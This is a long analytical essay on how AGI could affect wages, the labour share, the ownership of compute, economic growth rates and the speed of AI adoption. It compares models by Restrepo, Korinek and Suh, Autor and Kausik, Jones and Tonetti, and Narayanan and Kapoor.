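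**People value some work because a human does it.** No amount of compute can replace an athlete if the audience wants to watch a human struggle. Thompson and colleagues accept that such work need not stop growth, since AI would only have to do enough of the other work. But it could greatly affect wages. They note that people spend a larger share of their money on health care, entertainment and education as they get richer, whereas Restrepo's model assumes that growth doesn't change the pattern of demand.

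Suppose people in the bread and wine economy spent a tenth of all income on live human performance. With 9,900 units of compute, the 25 workers could leave winemaking to AI and perform instead. Each would earn 8.8 meals a day, eleven times the wage in the table, and their pay would keep growing with the economy. The labour share would stay at 10% instead of falling towards zero.

Restrepo replies in his slides that human performers have to compete with entertainment made by AI, and that their value depends on culture. He says the American football star Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia. He adds that even if everyone valued some art form without limit, it would support growing wages only for a select few. This last point is persuasive for sport, where millions of people can watch the same match, but less so for nursing, teaching or waiting at tables, where each worker can serve far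 fewer people. If rich societies insist on having people do that kind of work, many workers could share in growth.

**Scarce materials.** Restrepo argues that AGI can't make workers as a group worse off than they were before any automation, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and work as they used to. Each worker there would produce half a meal a day, as in the first row of the table. An efficient economy already gets the most it can from its workers, so moving them into the zone can't raise output. They must therefore earn at least half a meal a day outside it. But workers in the zone would also need land, energy and minerals, and would have to outbid the owners of AI systems for them. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails in that case. He expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources, and adds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", though many workers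 own no land.

**Losses compared with today.** Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but the economy is already partly automated. In the table, the wage is 0.5 meals without AI, 1 when AI can only bake, and 0.8 when it can do everything, so full automation leaves workers better off than no automation but worse off than partial automation. Thompson and colleagues think that today's workers may be in something like the partly automated case. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson, which found that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. This seems the most serious objection, since people deciding whether to welcome AGI will compare the wages it would bring with the wages they have now.

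Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep getting cheaper fast enough. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year in the late 1990s but only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. They cite an analysis of computer vision in which people remain cheaper than machines at some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

One of their examples is out of date. They suggest that matching people on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best AI score was then 16%, might take many orders of magnitude more compute. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

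The general objection about cost still stands. On the low estimate of the brain's computing power, matching the world's workforce would take almost 900 times as many chips as exist today. Buying chips at 900 times the sales rate in Nvidia's August results would cost about three times the world's annual output, so computing would have to become far cheaper first. It is getting cheaper partly through better use of each chip. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold.

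### Wages that rise and then collapse

An earlier model by Korinek and Suh sounds much gloomier. They also define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, firms first automate the tasks that require the least compute. Tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest.

Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also pushes wages down by crowding the same number of workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of those tasks. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later, so wages rise and then fall.

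The fall in wages can be very steep. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards wages peak, and then they lose about 85% of their value.

Saving and investment can delay the fall or prevent it. More machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer and therefore better paid, so wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

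| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The tasks that only people can do shrink by about 1% a year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
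| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse while some tasks still require people. A few remaining tasks that AI can't do therefore don't protect wages if too many workers compete for them.

These results are consistent with Restrepo's claim that workers as a group can't lose, though they seem to contradict it. In Korinek and Suh's equations, the wage after the collapse is exactly what workers would earn with no automation. Restrepo measures wage changes from an economy without AI, while Korinek and Suh's simulation starts from something like today's economy, with about 61% of tasks already automated and plenty of capital. Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.40, which falls by almost two-thirds to 0.50 after the collapse. Thompson and colleagues' worry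 about today's workers is therefore another form of the same result.

Several changes to the assumptions soften the outcome or make it worse:

- **Automated research:** if AI also speeds up technological progress, all work becomes more productive, and wages can grow again even after a collapse.
- **Reserved jobs:** society may decide to keep people as priests, judges or lawmakers. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", and enough of them would keep wages growing. A government could get the same result by slowing automation from about year 14 of the 20-year scenario. The economy would eventually forgo almost all of the output it could have had.
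- **Scarce minerals:** if minerals account for a tenth of production, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. After about 25 years, workers earn no more than the machines that could replace them.
- **Unequal skills:** if people differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the machine level.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) also divides workers into winners and losers, but by occupation. Workers whom AI can replace see their wages fall during the transition. Those who complement AI gain throughout, because firms need them both to build AI and to use it. In one version of the model, the wages of replaceable workers eventually settle at a constant fraction of GDP, so they share in later growth. This result depends on AI still needing human labour to produce it, and would not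 hold if AI could also build AI, as Restrepo's recipe allows.

### Rising wages with a falling labour share

A falling labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer, because the average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If the labour share falls from 50% to 1% while output per worker rises from 40 meals to 2,000, the average wage stays at 20 meals. If output per worker grows faster than the labour share shrinks, the average wage rises.

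Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is the usual situation in rich countries. They prove that, in a competitive economy, one labour share gives workers the highest wage, and that it depends only on capital per worker. When the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises the average wage. They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they examined. For the United States, they calculate that a 1% fall in the share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, raises wages by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

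The theorem is more reliable than the estimates, whose formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked. That logarithm depends on the unit of measurement. The United States has had very roughly $200 of capital for each hour worked in a year, and the logarithm of 200 is positive. In thousands of dollars, the same amount is 0.2, whose logarithm is negative. With the same estimated elasticity of substitution, the formula would then imply that a falling labour share lowers wages. A change of unit shouldn't reverse a finding about the economy, so the 2.4% and 16% figures deserve little weight.

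Autor and Kausik caution that their result concerns the average wage, so some workers can lose while the average rises. The result also assumes that new technology or investment causes the decline in the labour share. If the share falls because companies have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too.

Another model also gives reason for optimism about wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) finds that better AI raises wages unless it substitutes for labour much more closely than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come from the machines and software that economists have been able to study. AGI in Restrepo's sense can do anything a worker can, so it could be a far closer substitute than any of those technologies.

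Neither result rules out the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios. Wages can rise for decades while the labour share falls, and then drop. We can't tell from the last few decades of wage data how far away the peak is.

### Who receives the income

| Model | Wages | Who receives the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Settle at the value of the compute that workers save | Owners of compute, whose share approaches 100% |
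| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Rise with output | Owners of capital, who receive a little over a third |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI in 5 or 20 years | Collapse, then stay flat | Owners of capital, whose share approaches 100% |
| Korinek and Suh, scarce minerals | Rise, then fall | Owners of capital and of minerals |
| Autor and Kausik | Rise | Owners of capital, whose share grows |

In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, its income from capital rises by more than it loses in wages. In reality, the people who lose wages are often not the people who gain from capital. Lichtenberg quotes Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, as saying that 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets.

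Ownership of AI compute is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A company could therefore develop AGI first and still pay much of the resulting income to the companies that own the chips. The chips are also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Most countries would have little income from compute to tax or redistribute, unless their citizens owned shares in foreign companies.

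Restrepo's model assumes perfect competition, so anyone with chips can use the recipe for AGI without paying for it. If a single company kept the recipe secret, it could charge for access and take part of the income that the model assigns to compute. Competition between developers, or AI models that anyone can download, would lower that charge.

The high returns on chips may not last either. Korinek and Suh find that compute earns exceptional returns while it is scarce. Investors respond by building more, and returns fall until chips earn no more than other machines. Assets that nobody can build more of, such as land and certain minerals, could then be better to own.

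Restrepo suggests that governments could redistribute the gains through a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Many other mineral-rich countries have let a small elite take the money, with consequences for democracy as well as incomes. If labour's share were tiny, even a small public stake could make a large difference. In the bread and wine economy with 9,900 units of compute, all the workers together earn 20 meals a day, while a fund that owned 5% of the compute would earn 99.

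## How much faster the economy could grow

In the bread and wine economy, output grew fiftyfold once AI could do every job and had enough compute. Economists and AI developers disagree widely about how soon a real economy could do anything similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks of a "country of geniuses in a data center", and one blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In January 2026, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculated that automation would leave output in 2040 only 4% above its old trend. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

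History gives them some reason to. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year, the steady rate Karpathy described, for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. People's productivity has not risen in proportion to computing power, even though a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s.

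### What unlimited software would be worth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains this with weak links. In its model, production requires a fixed list of tasks, and people or machines do each one, whichever is cheaper. Every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the amount of some tasks becomes infinite.

How much an abundant task helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. When σ is below 1, output *Y* follows from the amounts *Y*ᵢ of the tasks by

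*Y*^(−*k*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ^(−*k*), where *k* = (1 − σ)/σ

and *a*ᵢ is the weight of each task. A scarce task adds a large term to the sum, while an unlimited one adds nothing. In a competitive economy, the share of income that a group of tasks earns equals its share of the sum. Making tasks with income share *s* unlimited therefore removes a fraction *s* of the sum and leaves 1 − *s*. Solving for *Y* shows that output is multiplied by

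(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, this works like travel time. If one leg takes half the hours of a journey, speeding up that leg can at most halve the total time.

| Share of income the tasks earn | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 33% (half of labour income) | 1.11 times | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
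| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

Unlimited software would thus make the economy about 2% richer at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti take a third of GDP as a rough figure for cognitive work that a remote worker could do at a computer. At σ = 0.3, the value they use, an unlimited supply of this work would raise output by 19%. The gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

The formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, but if AI did all cognitive work, the people and machines that used to do it could move to other tasks. If they were just as productive there, the gain would be (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ)), which is 78% instead of 19%. That is optimistic, because few accountants have the skills to work as electricians, for example, but 19% is still too low for an economy that has had time to adjust. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future do let workers and machines move between tasks.

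The value of σ matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it directly. Most of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite for the ease of replacing labour with machines lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower, because those estimates include firms' freedom to automate more tasks. When σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on something as it becomes abundant. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers' share of income, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew rapidly.

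Jones seems to have lowered his estimate since. In his summer 2026 article, as summarised in the Conversable Economist post, cognitive labour counts as half of all inputs, and replacing all of it adds 19% to GDP. The formula gives this figure at σ = 0.2. Other economists use higher values of σ, and some estimates based on how easily occupations replace one another are above 1.

### How much past growth came from automation

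To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in each decade since 1950. For American private business as a whole, the estimated automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

Combining this with official data, they infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. People's improvement and all other sources of progress together added roughly nothing.

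The share of growth due to automation depends on what counts as automation. A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper than a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The insurer in the earlier example saved $2 a claim in the year it switched to AI and $6 a claim the next year, because the AI kept improving. If only the gain at the moment of switching counts as automation, Jones and Tonetti put automation's share of growth at zero.

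Their other measure is the share of productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra labour and capital explain) that would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. That share is at least 87%. Machines would have become superb at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held the economy back.

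The 87% figure is fragile. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result nearly disappears. Jones and Tonetti warned in the January version that relying on ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results. In that version, they attributed essentially all productivity growth to automation, but *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, puts automation's share of economic growth at around half. It seems safe to say that automation mattered a great deal, but not to give a percentage.

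### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward, with machines helping to produce ideas as well as goods. More ideas lead to better machines, which take over more tasks and help produce more ideas. One simulation assumes that machines keep improving relative to people as they have in private business since 1950. The other assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones calls this faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), the slides from a talk on 1 May 2026, which contain the newest figures.

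| | Continuing the past | Moore's law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% a year | 4.7% a year |
| Later growth | 3.0% late in the century | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 |
| Income compared with the old 2% trend | 4% higher in 2040, 15% higher in 2060 | 1.5 times in 2030, 3.2 times in 2040, 23.5 times in 2050 |

Each simulation has three possible endings, depending on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If machines can eventually do every task, growth in the model accelerates until income becomes infinite at a finite date. That date is around 2060 in the March version of the faster case, and growth is faster still in the May version. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the third ending, which lies between these two, people's share of the tasks shrinks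 towards zero without reaching it.

In the slower simulation, the paths to the three endings look identical for about 75 years. An economist in 2090 who had watched growth rise slowly to 3% could not tell whether it would explode or stagnate.

The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, but apart from the rebound after the pandemic, the American economy has not grown that fast. So the 13% is better read as the growth rate 20 years after machines everywhere begin to improve the way computers do. If that began in 2026, growth would reach 13% in about 2046.

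Whether growth explodes in the in-between case depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number, Φ. As in the loop of AI research, there is a threshold: growth explodes when Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate when Φ is below 1. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (people's own improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ))/growth of total output

If σ is 0.3 and total output grows 3% a year, the past automation rate of 1.7% gives (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or about 1, and the computer industry's rate of about 4% gives 2. The full calculation for the historical case gives 0.95, which implies that growth settles at 19% a year in the very long run.

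The weak-link model is therefore less reassuring than its slow start suggests. By its own measure, the American economy has been close to the threshold for an explosion. With σ at 0.5 and the same automation rate, the approximation gives 1.3. In the model, growth is modest over the next few decades because the economy is so close to the threshold that each round of feedback is barely stronger or weaker than the last.

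### The case for an explosion

Explosive growth is possible because machines, unlike people, can be produced in factories. In today's economy, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are too few people to do the work that machines can't. If machines could do everything, doubling their number would double output, including the output of new machines.

Jones and Tonetti's parameters show how quickly growth could speed up. Capital is worth about 2.5 years of output and the economy invests 20% of output, so investment adds 8% to the capital stock each year. Wear removes 5%, so the stock grows by 3%. If machines could do all the work and became twice as productive, investment would add 16% and the stock would grow by 11% a year. If they became four times as productive, it would grow by 27%. At the computer industry's pace of improvement, those two doublings would take about 14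 years. Output would grow faster than the stock, because each machine would also be improving.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, find that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Without full automation, growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and even nearly complete automation can leave the economy growing at a steady rate. One of the Joneses also co-wrote the best-known argument for slow growth, so the dispute is mostly about how soon the conditions for explosive growth will hold. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) links these questions to AI more directly, with a model that connects compute, algorithms and automation to the wider economy.

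Fully automating the production of goods means automating physical work too. AGI that did only cognitive work could therefore produce a large one-off gain in output without starting explosive growth, because people would still have to build the robots.

### Growth of 15% in a single year

Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which includes a much higher figure. The paper, published by the Anthropic Institute, describes three scenarios for the American economy in 2030 without estimating how likely each one is. GDP grows by 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, compared with 2% without AI.

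The extreme scenario assumes that AI can do half of all the work people do and that firms use it for 60% of that work. It more than doubles productivity on those tasks. By 2030, GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and most of the gain comes in the last few years of that period.

This fast growth could therefore be temporary. As firms adopt AI for a given set of tasks, output grows very fast until it reaches a higher level. Growth then slows unless AI keeps taking on new tasks. Much of the extra output also comes from building 56% more capital. New ideas contribute well under 1%, although Korinek and colleagues say this is probably too low because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also omits rapid progress in robotics.

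The scenario shows that the economy can grow very fast for a few years even with weak links. Its σ of 0.5 still makes every task essential. Growth is 15% instead of 2.4% mainly because of how much work the scenario assumes AI takes over by 2030.

### Pace, elasticity and robots

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. In July 2026 he argued that Jones and Tonetti extrapolate a slow historical trend that AI has already broken. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. McCluskey expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, because the software can now learn and the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies that such robots won't exist until the 2040s or later, and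 that this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement.

He is right that the answer depends mostly on the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. That limit matters because factories could multiply even if patients still wanted human nurses. This is close to Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work.

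His evidence about robots is weaker. He relies on the fact that AI can complete longer and longer computer tasks, and assumes that this fast-growing trend carries over to physical work. The example of self-driving cars in Jones's slides is less encouraging. They first completed a long desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later, and driving is only one of thousands of physical tasks. But those cars did not have today's general-purpose models.

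McCluskey also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This goes too far, because the formula applies to anything scarce, and he expects limits such as energy to bind after 2030. Suppose energy and materials earn 5% of income and their supply can't grow, while everything else becomes unlimited. At σ = 0.3, output can then rise only 3.6-fold, as in the table's bottom row. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in about five years. To keep growing at 30%, it would need robots that can also build power stations and open mines at that pace, and permission to do so. The Conversable Economist post adds that slow organisational and political change can be a weak link.

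Coey criticises the structure of the January version rather than its dates. In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same percentage at every task, but Coey argues that firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. That is plausible, but research on bottlenecks was profitable in the past too, so the historical trend should already reflect some of it. AI would have to make this research much more productive than before to change that trend.

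He also raises a more serious objection, that the model takes its parameters from decades of data and holds them fixed, although AI might change them. In the March calibration, each doubling of the stock of ideas makes further progress eight times as hard. If AI helped researchers combine old ideas so well that each doubling made further progress only four times as hard, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, well above the threshold.

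Coey also proposes counting AI systems as digital workers that companies can add by investing. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at any task the machines can do, so calling them workers would change little unless they could also do the bottleneck tasks or multiply faster than other machines. Coey's point about people and AI working together seems more important. The model assigns each task to either people or machines, so better tools never make an electrician faster at rewiring. If AI can talk an apprentice through work that used to need an expert, people may improve at the remaining human tasks by much more than 0.5% a year, and those tasks would hold the economy back less.

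Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and neither he nor McCluskey has published one.

### What would separate the views

GDP growth will be a late and ambiguous signal. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so ordinary growth in 2026 would be consistent with all of them. A year or two of 6% growth outside a recovery from recession would be strong evidence against the "continuing the past" simulation, but it could be either the start of explosive growth or a temporary rise as firms catch up with existing AI. To indicate an explosion, growth would have to keep rising after firms had adopted the AI available at the time.

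Physical work should provide an earlier test. People did 19% of tasks in 2023. In 2030 they would still do about 17% at the historical rate of automation, or about 14% at the computer industry's rate. McCluskey's forecast requires that nearly everything growth depends on can be done without people by then. If contractors in 2030 can hire a robot to rewire an old house for less than an electrician charges, his forecast will have been much more accurate than the historical trend.

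Output per dollar of capital is another useful sign. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output, an economy growing by 30% a year would have to invest almost 90% of its output. Growth that fast therefore requires each dollar of capital to produce far more than it does now. But Jones and Tonetti calculate that the effective productivity of American capital fell by 1% a year between 1950 and 2023, because automation spread machines over more tasks. They would expect the decline to reverse once machines had no tasks left to take over.

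The share of income that goes to computing would also be a useful indicator. If AI gets much cheaper and that share falls, as happened with computers after 2000, other tasks are holding the economy back. If the share keeps rising while prices fall sharply, AI is probably taking over new tasks faster than its old ones lose value.

### What GDP leaves out

Nadella proposed 10% economic growth as a test for AGI. In Jones's simulations, growth passes 10% either in the 2030s or not this century, depending on how fast machines improve at every kind of work. Passing the test would depend as much on robots, power stations and investment as on any AI system's intelligence.

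GDP also misses much of what AI does for people. It counts what they pay for, so something useful that becomes nearly free can almost drop out of it. Suppose a family replaces a $5,000-a-year tutor with an AI tutor that costs $240 a year, and the child learns just as much. The family's spending on tutoring falls by 95%. Statisticians could correct for this by treating the change as a fall in the price of tutoring, but they would have to know that the two services were equally good. Korinek and colleagues leave out AI's use within the household because most household work was never in GDP.

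GDP does not show who gains. In one extreme scenario, output is 32% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5% higher. Income from capital is 81% higher, and almost 12% of workers are unemployed.

The growth estimates also leave out risks, which may arrive sooner than the benefits. Jones points out that improving one link in a chain does little, but breaking one can ruin the whole chain. A system that is superhuman only at software might add 2% to GDP and also enable someone to hack the financial system.

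In his slides, Jones puts a dollar value on such risks. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. GDP would have to stay 19% higher for over five years to make up for that risk. By the same valuation, if AI cured diseases and so removed a 1% risk of death, that would be worth $100,000 to each person, though GDP might include little more than the price of the drug.

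## How long capable AI takes to change the economy

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, by 2030 American firms use AI for 60% of the work it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption on that scale to take decades. People who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 could still expect very different economies if they disagree about how quickly firms will adopt it.

### From a capable model to a changed workplace

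*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the process by which AI changes the economy into four stages. Invention produces better AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product. The last stage is diffusion, which *Lab vs. Life* describes as the changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms that support adoption.

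The imaginary insurer in an earlier section handed all its claims to AI in the first year that doing so saved money. At that point, a real insurer would still have to connect the model to its policy documents, customer records and payment system, and decide what the model may do without human approval.

The insurer then has to find out whether the product is reliable. If handling a claim takes 20 steps and the AI gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of claims without a mistake. To complete 95% without a mistake, it has to get each step right 99.74% of the time. This assumes that mistakes are independent and nothing catches them, so an AI that checks its own work could do better. But a system can look nearly finished in a demonstration and still be far from ready to work alone.

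The insurer then has to reorganise. New staff learn the business on simple claims, so if AI handles those, it needs another way to train fraud investigators. Managers have to learn which of the AI's decisions to check. Before they start, the insurer, the software vendor and the AI developer will want to agree on who pays when the AI refuses a valid claim. A regulator may also demand a reason for every refusal.

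Rinehart (2026) argued in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that gains on individual tasks don't automatically raise a firm's productivity, partly because productivity depends heavily on these complementary investments.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

American factories went through something similar with electricity. Under steam power, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power to each machine. The machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, even if that didn't suit the order of production, and they all stopped when it did. Many of the first factories to buy electric motors replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

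The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production, house them in single-storey buildings with room for overhead cranes, and switch one off without stopping the rest. But these changes often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked.

The economic historian Paul David described the slow electrification of American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth then rose sharply in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the motors.

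Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built a general model of this delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a major new technology invest heavily in redesigning their work and retraining their staff, and official statistics mostly don't count this effort as output. In an invented example, a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For two years it moves some of them from production to redesigning the work around AI. In the third year everyone returns to production and makes 20% more than before.

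| Year | Employees producing | Employees redesigning | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% and then jumps by 50%, which gives the curve its J shape. The firm was never actually less productive than at the start. Its true gain is at most 20%, because part of the extra output is a return on the 30 person-years it spent on the redesign. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected the American figures for hidden investment related to computers and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

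The J-curve is a good reason not to read weak productivity figures as proof that AI achieves little. But a technology that was going to fail would also absorb years of effort without any return, so a dip doesn't show that gains are coming. Stronger evidence would be if firms that reorganised early became more productive than similar firms that had only bought subscriptions.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

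Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage, from developing AI to adopting it, has its own limit on how fast it can move. A laboratory may produce a better model every month, but that doesn't make hospitals retrain their staff any faster. AI Snake Oil describes diffusion as happening at "human (and societal) timescales".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" draws on their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, based on predictions such as who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical methods, which an organisation can inspect and explain.

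Radiology is a common example of failed predictions about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but also employs 55% more radiologists, according to Prospect. One rich hospital group is a small sample, and demand for scans may have risen for other reasons. Still, the example shows that a profession can use AI heavily and add jobs, at least while the AI does only some of the tasks.

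Narayanan and Kapoor continue to defend their timescale. In their September 2025 guide to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they stressed that people can get access to a new model instantly but take much longer to integrate it into their work. In World Bank slides based on the essay, Narayanan again says that the transformative effects will unfold over decades. On the role of labour, he writes that everything will change "yet mostly stay the same".

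In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, one critic accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That seems right, because we would see a slow start whether the technology took 40 years to change the economy or ten.

### Why AI might spread faster

Electricity needed power stations, cables and new factories, whereas most office workers can use AI in a browser on the computer they already have. Data centres are expensive, but an AI company can build them once and serve customers everywhere.

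AI is also easy to copy. When one insurer works out how to process claims with AI, its supplier can sell the same system to a hundred others, whereas each electrified factory needed its own engineers. Copying saves only part of the work, since every insurer has its own records and rules.

The newest argument is that AI can help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, test itself on old cases and teach the staff. Astra can operate ordinary programs through the screen, which removes some of the need for special connections. How much time this saves depends on which steps take longest. Suppose the insurer's project has four steps, one after the other (again with invented numbers):

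| Step | Without AI's help | AI builds the software | AI also halves testing and retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the product | 4 months | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Testing it on real claims | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Reorganising and retraining | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Settling liability and getting approval | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 36 months | 32.4 | 22.4 |

Building the software ten times faster shortens the project by only a tenth. Even with much more help, the project takes nearly two years. That is still much less than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, so most of the delay they expect must come from firms that start late.

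Competition could make established firms reorganise sooner. A new insurer has no old procedures to change, just as a new factory had no shafts to remove. If new firms can offer the same cover for much less, the established ones have to reorganise or lose their customers. There are early signs of such firms. Research that Brynjolfsson and two co-authors cite in their work on employment suggests that start-ups built around AI employ fewer people, with a larger share in technical and senior roles. This pressure will be weaker in industries where a newcomer needs a licence, a hospital or a long record of trust.

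### Trying AI and working with it

By late 2024, nearly 40% of American adults under 65 said they used AI tools. Fruits and Stout (2026) note in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that personal computers and the internet spread more slowly at the same stage.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans about how long they use generative AI at work. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, they estimate that in August 2025 people used it during 5.7% of all working hours, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. It saved them time equal to about 1.6% of all working hours. If workers had turned all that time into extra output, AI would have added a little over half a percentage point a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT appeared.

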